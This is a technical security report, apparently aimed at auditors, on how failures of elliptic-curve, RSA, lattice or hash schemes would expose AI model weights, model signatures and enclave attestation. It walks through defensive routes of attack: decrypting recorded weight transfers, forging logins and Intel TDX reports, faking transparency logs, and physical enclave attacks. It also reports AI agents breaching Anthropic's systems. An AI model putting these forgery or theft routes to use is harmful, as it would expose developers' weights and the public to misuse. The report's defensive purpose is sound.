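| All RSA and elliptic curves fail | Safe | Readable unless it used ML-KEM | Exposed if the wrapping uses RSA or any curve | Forgeable unless it requires a post-quantum signature |
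| Lattice schemes fail | Safe | Readable if it used ML-KEM alone | Exposed if the wrapping uses ML-KEM alone | Forgeable if it relies on ML-DSA alone |
| A cipher or hash function fails | If AES fails, anyone with a copy can read it | If AES fails, readable | If AES fails, the thief no longer needs the key | If the hash fails, possibly forgeable |

The stored file stays secret in the first three cases because nothing stored with it depends on a public-key problem. A thief who copies the disk gets only AES ciphertext and a key that is also encrypted with AES. AES-256 would also remain secure against a quantum computer.

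Weights encrypted with AES-256 are no more secure than the public-key scheme used to wrap their data key. Suppose a thief copied a backup in 2026 that contained both the encrypted weights and their AES-256 key wrapped under P-256. If the company rewraps the key under ML-KEM in 2027, its new backups are safer, but the thief still has the old one and can decrypt the weights if they can break P-256.

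An attacker with a forged login may not need to break the encryption on the stored file, because the key management system will release the data key to anyone whose credentials it accepts.

### A transfer recorded in 2026

Suppose that in March 2026 a company decrypted a stored 2-terabyte model and sent it from one data centre to another. It used 64 parallel connections, each with its own X25519 key exchange, and an attacker recorded them all. At 100 gigabits a second, the transfer took under three minutes, and the recording fits on an ordinary hard drive.

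*NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's view that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The agency was addressing operators of national security systems, but the method works on any encrypted traffic an attacker can intercept.

The attacker has to break all 64 exchanges to recover the whole model. A quantum computer would take about 21 hours at the speed Babbush and colleagues estimate, or 21 months at the speed of Cain and colleagues' atom-based design. Nobody has published how much computation the classical attack that journalists reported in December would take.

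The attacker's incentive depends on how much the weights are still worth. A competitor mainly saves the cost of training a similar model. If training cost $200 million in 2026 and the cost of matching the result falls by a factor of three each year, the saving is about $22 million in 2028 and $800,000 in 2031. A group without the chips or staff to train a model might pay more for the weights.

The danger to the public may last longer. A model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't lose that ability with age. But RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has released it publicly, and roughly the same is true once anyone can download an equally capable model. A stolen copy therefore stays dangerous for as long as its worst abilities are hard to get elsewhere. If governments and companies keep those abilities out of freely available models,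 the old weights will need protection for longer.

The next table shows how long an attacker would hold useful weights under three assumptions: the reported classical attack becomes affordable against X25519 in 2027, a quantum computer arrives in 2030, or one arrives in 2033.

| How long the weights matter | Broken in 2027 | Broken in 2030 | Broken in 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2028: they save a competitor money | 1 year | No exposure | No exposure |
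| Until 2031: freely available models then catch up | 4 years | 1 year | No exposure |
| Until 2036: other developers keep the dangerous ability restricted | 9 years | 6 years | 3 years |

If quantum computers were the only threat, most models sent in 2026 would probably lose their value before anyone could decrypt them. The December findings make this less certain, because a classical attack could arrive while the weights are still valuable. A company can't erase an attacker's recording, but it can list the models it sent using only a 256-bit curve, starting with the most dangerous. It would then know which abilities might reach an attacker and could prepare defences against them.

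### Thieves who go around the encryption

Security engineers might reasonably object that a thief would find an easier way to steal weights than breaking the cryptography. RAND lists 38 ways to steal them, including bribes, malicious devices and attacks on unpatched software, and only a few involve flaws in cryptography. Recent incidents also support the objection.

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents entered through other companies' business software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the startup had not reached model weights, source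 code or customers' conversations.

The two companies dispute how serious this was. Anthropic told the *Washington Post* that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic also said its monitoring flagged some of the activity and that it cut off access the same day. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft findings for the newspaper. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*), he thinks outside software is a hard problem everywhere but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

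No public account suggests that Cathedral had to break any cryptography. The incident is weaker evidence about the weights, because nobody has said how they were protected or whether the agents tried to reach them.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes an earlier case, from April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Stronger encryption would not have stopped them either. They used the model without taking its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

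The objection is therefore right for most thieves, but it is less convincing for a state that can tap the cables between data centres. Decrypting a recorded transfer doesn't require breaking into the company's systems, so the company's monitoring can't detect it. The state may also prefer to attack the encryption if the company has closed the easier routes.

The other defences also depend heavily on cryptography, which weakens the objection. When an administrator logs in, a hardware security key signs a challenge, most often with P-256. A central login service then issues a signed token that other systems accept. Many of these services sign with RSA, which would survive the first failure case, but the hardware key might not. An attacker who could forge the key's signature would not need to trick or bribe anyone, and the login would look ordinary in the access log. Requiring two people to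 approve a request wouldn't help if the attacker could forge both approvals.

Microsoft disclosed in 2023 that a hacking group it calls Storm-0558 had used a stolen signing key to forge login tokens and read customers' email. Microsoft could revoke that one key, but a mathematical break would expose every key of that type.

Physical limits on the flow of data don't depend on signatures. If hardware restricts the connection out of the weight store to one megabit a second, copying a 2-terabyte model takes about 185 days, even for someone with a perfectly forged login. RAND's experts disagreed about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely hamper legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues make them central to their design, which assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. The auditor should check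 who can change the limit, because an attacker who can forge an administrator's login can raise any limit that the administrator can change remotely.

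## Signing models so that users can tell they are genuine

Users who download a model's weights need to know that the files are the ones the publisher released. The files may pass through a model hub, a mirror and a company's internal server on the way, and anyone who controls one of these could alter them. Users may not notice from the model's behaviour, because a tampered model can behave normally on almost every input. With a digital signature, they can check directly whether the files have been altered.

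### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a specific private key signed a set of files, and that nobody has changed the files since. The signer can also attach claims about the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, covers claims about how the developer made the model, what data they used, and properties such as a benchmark score. The signature shows who made a claim, but users still have to decide whether to believe the signer.

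A valid signature does not show that a model is safe, because a developer can sign a model that contains a backdoor, knowingly or not. It also does not show that the signer trained the model, since anyone can sign a copy with their own key. An old version with a known flaw keeps its valid signature, so a hub could serve that version instead of the corrected one.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between.

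### From files to a signed manifest

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) announced its Model Signing specification in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that works for models of any type or size. The Sigstore project maintains the reference software, a Python library called model-signing.

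The library first computes a digest of every file. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documentation gives SHA-256 as the default and BLAKE2 and BLAKE3 as alternatives. Hashing is the slowest step because the computer has to read the whole model, so the library can split large files into 1-gigabyte pieces and hash them in parallel. By default, it skips the files that the version-control system Git uses, and the signer can exclude others, such as a README. The signature doesn't protect excluded files, so an auditor should check that the list of exclusions contains nothing the model loads or runs.

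The library then builds a manifest, which lists each file's path beside its digest. One signature over the manifest covers the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the file that defines how to split text into tokens), so nobody can combine weights from one release with a tokenizer from another without being detected. The library saves the manifest and its signature in a small separate file and leaves the model's files unchanged.

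To verify the model, the user's software checks the signature, recomputes every digest and compares the results with the manifest. Verification fails if any digest doesn't match. The user also has to specify which signer to trust, because Sigstore has a default method for signing but, according to the Sigstore project, "no sensible defaults" for verification. Copying the expected signer's name from the download page gains the user little, since whoever replaced the model may have replaced the name too.

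### Short-lived certificates and a public log

A company that signs with its own long-lived key has to guard it for years. Sigstore, a free public signing service, removes the need for such a key. The signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and the signing software creates a new key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that ties the public key to that login. The software signs the manifest and then no longer needs the private key.

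Sigstore also records the signature in a public log called Rekor, which stores its entries in a Merkle tree. The log regularly signs the tree's top digest, producing a checkpoint. Independent witnesses can check that the log has added entries since the last checkpoint without changing or removing old ones, then sign the new checkpoint. The user's software confirms that the log contains the model's entry and that the signer made this entry while the certificate was valid.

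Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for models partly because its log prevents a split view, in which an attacker shows one user a different version from everyone else. Signers can also search the log for signatures they did not make, but this helps only if someone checks. Sigstore's manual, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), advises signers to watch for their own names, but in early 2026 the project was still building a public website for doing so.

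The table gives the algorithms in the current documentation.

| Part | Default or documented example | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| File digests | SHA-256 | BLAKE2, BLAKE3 |
| Signature through Sigstore | P-256 with SHA-256 | P-384, P-521, Ed25519 or RSA, if the service's operator allows them |
| Signature with the company's own key | P-256 in the manual's example | Other elliptic-curve keys, or a certificate |
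| Signature with a key in a hardware device | None | P-256, P-384 or P-521 only |
| Checkpoints in the newer version of Rekor | Ed25519 | ML-DSA as a second signature (proposed) |

Every public-key default in the table belongs to the 256-bit family that the December findings probably affect. According to *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, Sigstore's developers deliberately fixed P-256 and SHA-256 throughout most of the system. Other systems had read the choice of algorithm from the signed data, and in one well-known case attackers could set it to "none". Trail of Bits has since helped to add a choice of approved algorithm combinations, which the operator sets in advance.

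### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a company that signs its models. The Coalition for Secure AI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has carried an OpenSSF signature, and calls NGC the first major model hub to sign models at scale. Sigstore dates the adoption to July, so an auditor should check whether a model from that spring is signed. Google planned in 2025 to build the signing library into model hubs' upload process.

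Nobody appears to have published figures on how often users verify these signatures. The rate is probably low where checking is manual, since users have to install a separate tool and find out whose signatures to trust. Automatic checks are more promising, and Sigstore offers one for Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software across their servers. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking a model both after downloading it and just before loading it into memory, because someone could alter the stored copy in between.

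Sigstore also has a much wider role in ordinary software. The main package repositories for Python and Java accept its signatures, so a forger who defeated it might be able to attack the program that runs a model rather than the model itself.

### Records of how a model was made

A provenance record lists the process and inputs that produced a model. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, an auditor can search these records for every model trained on it. SLSA, a common format for software build records, also works for models. A related Sigstore project generates these records on GitHub's and Google's build services. A developer who fine-tunes another company's model can identify the original by its digest, which links the finished model back to the first training run.

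The record is only as reliable as the system that wrote it. A company that controls its own build machines could make them record the wrong dataset and then sign the result. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that an outside attacker would have to compromise both the build system and the signing system to hide their involvement. An attacker who could break the signature scheme mathematically would not need to compromise the signing system.

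### What a forger could do

If a company signs its models with its own P-256 key and the 256-bit curves fail, a forger can compute the private key from the published public key and sign a modified model. The signature need not appear in any public log, so the company may never learn of the forgery. The forger still has to deliver the files, for example by breaking into a model hub.

Sigstore's signing keys are less useful to a forger because each is valid for only ten minutes. Someone who works out a key later can't use it if the user's software checks that the log entry was made while the certificate was valid. The fastest quantum attack in the estimates above takes about 20 minutes, only about twice as long as a key is valid, and the reported classical attack could be faster.

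Software does not always make that comparison. OSV's *CVE-2026-48791*, an entry in a database of software flaws, describes a version of Sigstore's Java client whose developers had removed the check by mistake and whose test for the check was faulty. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the Go client, which could accept new signatures from someone holding an expired long-lived key. Developers have fixed both flaws.

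A forger would gain more from breaking Fulcio's own key and issuing a certificate in any company's name. An auditor should find out which curve that key uses, because a P-384 key would survive the first failure case. Hayden-IO notes in *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*, a proposal to the Sigstore project, that the forged signature would still have to appear in the log, where the company could find it. But the log doesn't block forgeries, so some users might have run the model by then.

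This protection fails if the forger can also sign for the log and its witnesses. The forger can then build a private copy of the log that includes the forged entry, sign its checkpoint and add the witnesses' signatures. The user's check succeeds, and the company sees nothing wrong because it is watching the real log. Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* also describes how a forged checkpoint could make an honest log appear to have rewritten its history, and users would have no way to tell that it hadn't.

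### Protecting older signatures

Once P-256 is broken, a forger can backdate a signature, so someone who downloads a model in 2028 needs independent evidence that its signature really dates from 2025.

Hayden-IO proposes signing each Rekor checkpoint with ML-DSA as well as Ed25519. Once an attack on the older signature algorithms becomes known, users could choose a cutoff in the log. They would accept signatures made with those algorithms if they were recorded before the cutoff and the checkpoint's ML-DSA signature is valid, and require post-quantum signatures after it. A trusted timestamp can serve the same purpose if the timestamping service signs it with an algorithm that hasn't been broken, so a P-256 timestamp would add no protection to a P-256 signature.

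The cutoff has to come before the first forgery, but users may not know when that was, because another group could have found the December weakness before Anthropic and OpenAI did. A forgery logged before the cutoff would have a genuine date and a genuine post-quantum checkpoint, and probably only the company whose signature was forged would recognise it.

### Applying the four failure cases

| Failure case | Company's own key | Sigstore | What may still help |
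|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curves fail | Forgeable if the key is P-256 or Ed25519 | Log and witness signatures that use these curves become forgeable, so forgeries can stay hidden | Digests saved before the break; timestamps signed with RSA or P-384 |
| All RSA and elliptic curves fail | Forgeable with any key type in the table above | As above; attackers can also forge certificates and login tokens | Digests saved before the break; post-quantum checkpoints or timestamps |
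| Lattice schemes fail | No effect yet; forgeable once users accept ML-DSA alone | No effect yet; later, ML-DSA checkpoints stop protecting old signatures | RSA and elliptic-curve signatures |
| A cipher or hash function fails | If SHA-256 fails, two different models may share one valid signature | As above, and the log's tree is no longer reliable | Digests made earlier with a different hash function |

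A broken cipher does not directly affect model signatures, because signing uses no encryption. If SHA-256's collision resistance fails, a dishonest publisher could submit a harmless model to an auditor and send users a harmful one with the same digest.

### Post-quantum support so far

Sigstore (2025) planned to let people experiment with post-quantum keys immediately, but to keep its public services on the older algorithms until Go, the programming language they use, had a well-tested implementation. It thought ordinary users had little reason to worry at the time. That was reasonable when the main threat was a future quantum computer, but is less so now that someone has reportedly found a classical attack on elliptic curves.

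Many of the components for signing models with ML-DSA already exist. Sigstore's list of permitted algorithms includes it, and Trail of Bits has written code for it. Transparency.dev reports that Tessera, Google's software for operating transparency logs, supports ML-DSA, and that some logs already publish checkpoints signed this way, with matching signatures from test witnesses.

The public Sigstore service is further behind. Sigstore (2026) reported in the first quarter that its community had proposed a timeline for adopting post-quantum signatures and was starting on the design. *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) presented three working prototypes but left open which one the project should adopt.

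The simplest prototype adds an ML-DSA signature to the log's records and checkpoints. Certificates can still be forged, so Conner calls it "PQC monitoring" rather than post-quantum signing. The second gives each certificate an extra signature that older software can ignore. The third signs certificates in batches, which saves space but makes signers wait and requires every user to update their software. The signature file grows from 6.5 kilobytes to between 15 and 44. This is small compared with a large model but adds up for a log that stores millions of entries. According to Conner's comparison, none of the three protects the model's signature unless the signer also uses a post-quantum key.

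A company that signs models with its own key can't simply switch to post-quantum signatures either. The manual for version 1.1.1 of the signing library, from October 2025, lists none.

### Re-signing a published model

Suppose a company published a 150-gigabyte model in August 2025, as 30 weight files of 5 gigabytes each plus a few small files. It signed the manifest with its own P-256 key, and in January 2027 it decides to replace the signature.

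1. The company takes the files from its offline archive and not from the hub. If someone had tampered with the hub's copy, re-signing it would make the tampered model look genuine.
2. It recomputes the manifest, which takes about five minutes at 500 megabytes a second. It compares the digests with a record that an outside auditor has held since 2025. They match, because a change of signing key doesn't alter the files.
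3. It signs the manifest with a P-384 key, which the current library supports, and separately with ML-DSA, using another tool. It asks a timestamp service that doesn't rely on a 256-bit curve to date both signatures.
4. It uploads the two signature files beside the model. Existing users download a few kilobytes and rehash the copy they already have.
5. It distributes the new public keys by a route that the old key doesn't protect. An announcement signed with P-256 would prove nothing, and a forger might be able to impersonate a website that has a P-256 certificate. The company therefore gives the keys to large customers in person and publishes them in several independent places.
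6. It tells users to set their software to require both new signatures and reject the old one.

If users skip the last step, a forger can leave out the new signatures and supply only a forged P-256 one. A draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards, warns of the same kind of downgrade with certificates.

Companies that fine-tuned the model can keep the digest in their provenance records because the original files haven't changed. But they need to replace any P-256 signatures on their own models, and their users have to update their software too.

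## Proving what a machine is running: attestation and secure enclaves

Attestation gives a customer who sends prompts to someone else's server some evidence of what that server is running. The device signs a statement about its own identity and the software it is running, and anyone who trusts the device maker's public key can verify it. The customer needs this evidence because, unlike a user who downloads a signed model and can recompute its digest, they have no files to check.

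Chipmakers usually pair attestation with a secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should not be able to read. Intel's older SGX protects part of a program, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), which suits AI software better. The first enclaves covered only the central processor and its memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so NVIDIA extended the protection to its GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation.

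### From a key in the chip to a released secret

Attestation starts in the factory, where the maker puts a secret key in each chip and certifies the matching public key. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a key fused into every GPU. At startup, the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware and blocks anything unsigned.

The machine also measures its software, which means hashing each component before running it. It keeps the results in special registers that software can add to but not overwrite. Each new component changes the register by this rule, where ‖ means joining two values end to end:

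new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ digest of the next component)

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they ran. Software that starts later can't change it back to the value that trusted software would have produced without breaking the hash function.

The verifier sends the machine a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report. The machine puts its measurements in a report and signs it. A TDX report also has 64 bytes that the software inside the enclave can fill, usually with a digest of the random number and a new public key, whose private half never leaves the enclave. Whoever accepts the report can then encrypt a secret to that key.

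To check the signature, the verifier follows a certificate chain from the chip to the manufacturer's root certificate. A valid chain shows only that a genuine chip signed the report, so the verifier must also compare the report's measurements with those of approved software. Intel lets the verifier choose which checks to apply, so two companies that use attestation may be enforcing very different rules.

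Verifying an attestation report takes a lot of judgement. Intel's verification library can return eleven results for a TDX report. One means everything is up to date, and three are failures, such as an invalid signature. The other seven mean the report is genuine but the machine lacks a patch, has a risky setting, or needs some other attention. The library reports expired certificates separately and doesn't treat them as an error, so a carelessly written program could ignore them. The verifier must also reject any machine in debug mode, which lets the server's operator read the protected memory.

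If the checks pass, the verifier releases the secret, which might be a prompt or the decryption key for a model's weights. If the report was forged, the attacker then has the secret, and nobody can take it back.

A measurement identifies software but doesn't show that it is safe. An auditor needs to inspect the source code, build it and get the same digest, or rely on someone who has done so.

### One confidential query

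Suppose a hospital wants to send a patient's notes to a model on a rented server with an Intel TDX processor and an NVIDIA Hopper GPU.

1. The processor starts a protected virtual machine, measures its contents and encrypts its memory.
2. The GPU switches to confidential mode. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of technical notes, this cuts the rest of the server off from the protected GPU memory and nearly all the GPU's controls. About a thousand control registers stay reachable for tasks such as power management.
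3. The virtual machine asks the GPU for its certificates and measurements. It checks the chain against its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates.
4. The virtual machine creates a key pair and requests a processor report containing a digest of the public key and the hospital's random number.
5. The hospital has both sets of evidence checked. It could use a service in which Intel verifies the processor's report, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and combines both results in one signed token.
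6. The hospital encrypts the notes to the virtual machine's key and sends them.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the notes in its protected memory, which the GPU can't read. It encrypts them again under a key it shares with the GPU and puts them in ordinary memory. The GPU copies them, decrypts them and runs the model.
8. The answer returns by the same route in reverse.

Anyone with access to the server can read the ordinary memory used in step 7, but the data there is encrypted. Newer equipment can bypass this memory and send data directly to the GPU over an encrypted link. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this.

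The query's security depends on two makers' certificate chains, the tokens their verification services sign, the key exchange with the hospital, and AES. A genuine GPU can't protect the notes if the processor report is forged, because the virtual machine sees them before the GPU does. An attacker who impersonates the virtual machine can read the notes and then pass them to a genuine GPU.

NVIDIA also runs a service that supplies reference measurements for its firmware. The auditor should record how that service and the revocation service sign their responses, because a forged response could make bad firmware look approved.

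### Which algorithms the makers use

Intel's chain is the most exposed to the December findings. Its 2024 documentation gives P-256 as the algorithm for signing TDX reports and lists P-384 as "currently not supported". Intel's root certificate and the certificates for individual chips also use P-256. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a chain with no 256-bit curve.

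NVIDIA's white paper doesn't name algorithms, but the company's open-source verifier checks for P-384 signatures from Hopper GPUs. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which isolate part of a rented AWS server, also use P-384. A TPM, a separate security chip, can report what a computer loaded at startup but can't hide a running program from the computer's owner. Garrett notes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256.

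| Technology | Signature on the report | Certificates above it | Memory encryption | P-256 in the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | P-256 | P-256 | AES with 128-bit keys; 256-bit on newer processors | Yes, at every link |
| AMD SEV-SNP | P-384 | RSA-4096 | AES with 128-bit keys; 256-bit from the EPYC 8004 and 9004 series | No |
| NVIDIA Hopper GPUs | P-384 | P-384 | AES between processor and GPU; none for memory inside the GPU package | No |
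| AWS Nitro Enclaves | P-384 | P-384 | Depends on the server's processor | No |
| Older TPMs | RSA-2048 or P-256 | Varies by maker | None | Often |

An auditor should confirm each entry with the supplier, because algorithms can change between product generations and software releases. The 128-bit memory keys are a much smaller concern than P-256, because a quantum search for a key would take far too long and the data usually stays in memory only briefly.

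### What can change after sale

AMD replaces a chip's signing key whenever the firmware version changes. This limits the damage if someone extracts a key from an unpatched chip, because that key can't sign for patched firmware. But the new key still uses P-384, and the RSA root above it is harder to change. AMD makes one root key for each product line and binds its public half to every device. The root certificate lasts 25 years, so one issued in 2025 would not expire until 2050, long after a quantum computer could plausibly have broken its key.

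Intel has more room to change, at least in principle. Software inside an SGX enclave creates the key that signs TDX reports, and the report format already reserves a code for P-384. Intel also has a routine way to update this software. *Platform Security Guidance* describes a recovery process in which Intel issues newly signed components, operators install them, and verifiers use attestation to check which machines have them. But moving the signing key to P-384 would achieve little unless Intel also replaced the P-256 certificates above it.

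Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported in October 2026 that Intel will drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and concentrate on TDX. An SGX enclave currently signs TDX reports, so later processors will need another way to sign them, and that would be a good time to abandon P-256. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s, so some servers could keep signing with P-256 until then unless Intel changes their software sooner.

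The key fused into a GPU can't be replaced, though NVIDIA can revoke its certificate. AWS runs both the hardware and the certificate authority behind Nitro, so it can change algorithms on its own, but customers would have to update any software that expects the old root.

Some chipmakers have announced post-quantum features, but these mostly concern firmware. In *Securing the Future*, Intel promises full post-quantum compliance on all new platforms by 2030. It has already introduced stronger memory encryption and quantum-resistant checks on microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. The page doesn't mention attestation. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel's new plans for TDX include post-quantum cryptography.

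AMD lists post-quantum support for its EPYC 9006 processors as "LMS only". LMS is a hash-based signature scheme in which each key can safely sign only a limited number of messages. It suits signing firmware that is released a few times a year, but not signing attestation reports, which a chip may do thousands of times a day. StorageReview describes the same processors as having a root of trust "with RSA-4K and post-quantum algorithms", and a buyer could easily think the post-quantum protection covers more than it does.

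The EPYC 9006 also includes Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that any chip maker can build in. CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists ML-DSA and a quantum-resistant device identity among the features of Caliptra 2.0, and a post-quantum attestation report would need both. AMD's "LMS only" suggests that its chip doesn't offer them all. The auditor should therefore ask a supplier which algorithm signs the attestation report, since the auditor can't tell from "includes Caliptra" or "post-quantum ready".

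### Uses in AI safety

Enclaves can protect model weights while a server is using them, because the key management system can withhold the data key from any virtual machine without an approved measurement. Someone who controls the rest of the server, such as a cloud provider's employee, should then see only encrypted memory. The enclave doesn't protect against a flaw in the approved software, which an attacker might exploit to make the software send out the weights.

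Private inference protects the customer's data from the company that runs the model. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too large for a phone to handle. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running approved software can read it, and Apple publishes the measurements of that software in a public log. If Apple approved a special version that recorded one person's requests, outside researchers could see from the log that another version existed and examine it.

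A company that can't read its customers' prompts can't check them for misuse either. One answer is to run an automatic misuse filter inside the enclave. The filter is then part of the measured software, so customers can find out what it does and a regulator can check that the company hasn't removed it.

Enclaves could also let an outside evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets, as in the double-blind evaluations described earlier. Suppose an evaluator has 500 private questions about dangerous biology, and a developer has a model it won't release. They agree on a small program that runs the model on the questions and prints a single score. Both inspect the code and compute its measurement. The evaluator encrypts the questions and the developer encrypts the weights, so that only an enclave with that measurement can decrypt them.

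The printed output needs as much scrutiny as the cryptography. A program that printed every answer could reveal the questions to the developer, while one that printed detailed probabilities could help the evaluator copy the model. A single score leaks very little, but the evaluator can't use it to find out why the model failed.

Using a neutral data centre would also be safer, because a developer that owns the server has both a reason to learn the questions and unlimited physical access to the machine. Governments that want to use attestation to enforce rules on AI chips face the same difficulty, because the owner of the chips may be the one breaking the rules.

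### Enclaves can fail with their mathematics intact

In 2025, university researchers published three attacks that defeated enclaves by attaching cheap hardware to a server. None of the attacks broke AES or any signature scheme.

| Attack | Result | Cost of equipment | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Defeated the protection of Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP memory | About $50 | Intel and AMD: physical attacks are outside their threat models |
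| WireTap | Recovered the key that signs an SGX machine's reports | Under $1,000 | Intel: outside its threat model |
| TEE.fail | Recovered signing keys from Intel TDX and SGX machines and secrets from AMD SEV-SNP; undermined the GPU attestation that relies on them | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: outside their threat models |

Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail worked on DDR5. Later attacks include DDRop, which works against Intel's and AMD's current technologies if the attacker controls the server and hardware attached to its DDR5 memory (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

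Chipmakers sometimes fix problems they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access. AMD placed the attack outside the SEV-SNP threat model but still issued firmware updates in December 2025 as an additional defence.

The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears remote hackers and rents servers in a guarded data centre. It is much less reassuring for someone who distrusts the server's owner, because the owner can attach any equipment to it.

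Attackers can forge reports even if an operator guards its own servers, because a report-signing key works anywhere. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key and sign false reports for a program running outside any enclave. A verifier can make this harder by accepting reports only from a list of known chips. Intel's documentation mentions a platform identifier that verifiers can use for this kind of ownership check. The chip's maker can also revoke a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft.

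The protocol that connects a customer to an enclave can also fail. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker could silently redirect a connection, so the customer checked a genuine server but encrypted data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected real products, including the private AI service Meta built for WhatsApp. Attestation shows which software a machine is running but not where the machine is or who controls it, so an auditor should ask how the customer knows that the attested machine is the one at the other end of the connection.

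### Applying the four failure cases

| Failure case | Intel TDX reports | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA GPU reports | Prompts recorded in transit | Data in encrypted memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curves fail | Forgeable, from the root down | Still sound | Readable if the enclave's key used X25519 or P-256 alone | Safe |
| All RSA and elliptic curves fail | Forgeable | Forgeable | Readable unless the connection also used ML-KEM | Safe |
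| Lattice schemes fail | No effect until reports use ML-DSA | No effect until reports use ML-DSA | Readable if the connection used ML-KEM alone | Safe |
| A cipher or hash function fails | If the hash fails, a harmful program may share an approved measurement | As for Intel | If AES fails, readable | If AES fails, readable by someone with access to the memory |

In the first two cases, the data already in memory stays safe, but the attacker doesn't need it. A forger who computed Intel's private root key from its public certificate could invent a chip, certify it and sign a false report that it was running the approved software. The key management system would then send the key that decrypts the weights to an ordinary computer. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, but not physical access to a server that held them.

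The defences against a stolen chip key fail against a forger who can issue chip certificates. The forger can give an invented chip the identifier of a real one, so a list of known chips doesn't help. Revoking one chip's certificate doesn't help either, because the forger can issue more. Intel would have to replace its root, and every verifier would have to stop trusting the old one.

A company choosing servers now can avoid the first case by using SEV-SNP instead of TDX, provided the rest of the system doesn't depend on a 256-bit curve. It would still be exposed to the second case and to physical attacks. A company that already relies on TDX can add conditions that don't depend on Intel's signature. For example, its key management system could accept requests only over a private cable from a locked room and limit how many machines receive the weights in a day.

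Private inference has fewer fallbacks because its customers can't inspect the provider's building. If attestation fails, they can rely only on the provider's promise not to read their data.

### A weak key in hardware or a strong key on disk

Many companies keep a private key in each computer's TPM and use it to prove to internal services that the computer is theirs. Older TPMs can't hold a P-384 or ML-DSA key. A company could store one of these stronger keys on disk instead, but then an intruder who gained control of the computer could copy the key and use it from anywhere.

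The weak key may still be the better choice, as Garrett argues, if breaking P-256 costs more than extracting a key from a TPM, which probably costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. Garrett admits to having no idea what breaking P-256 costs, and nobody can settle the question without that number.

An attacker will choose the cheapest route, so the TPM is the better choice when extracting its key and breaking P-256 both cost more than copying a key from the disk. Suppose extraction costs $30,000, breaking P-256 costs $10,000 and copying from the disk costs $2,000. The weak key in the TPM is still the better choice, even though breaking it has become cheaper than extracting it, so Garrett's condition is stricter than it needs to be.

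A rough calculation shows how much weaker P-256 would have to be for breaking a key to cost as little as extracting it. Suppose a rented GPU costs $1 an hour and performs 8 billion curve operations a second. For $30,000, the cost of extraction, an attacker gets 30,000 hours, or about 2^60 operations. Breaking a P-256 key now takes about 2^128 operations, so P-256 would have to lose some 68 bits of security. An attack might need a different kind of operation or a lot of memory, which would change the price considerably.

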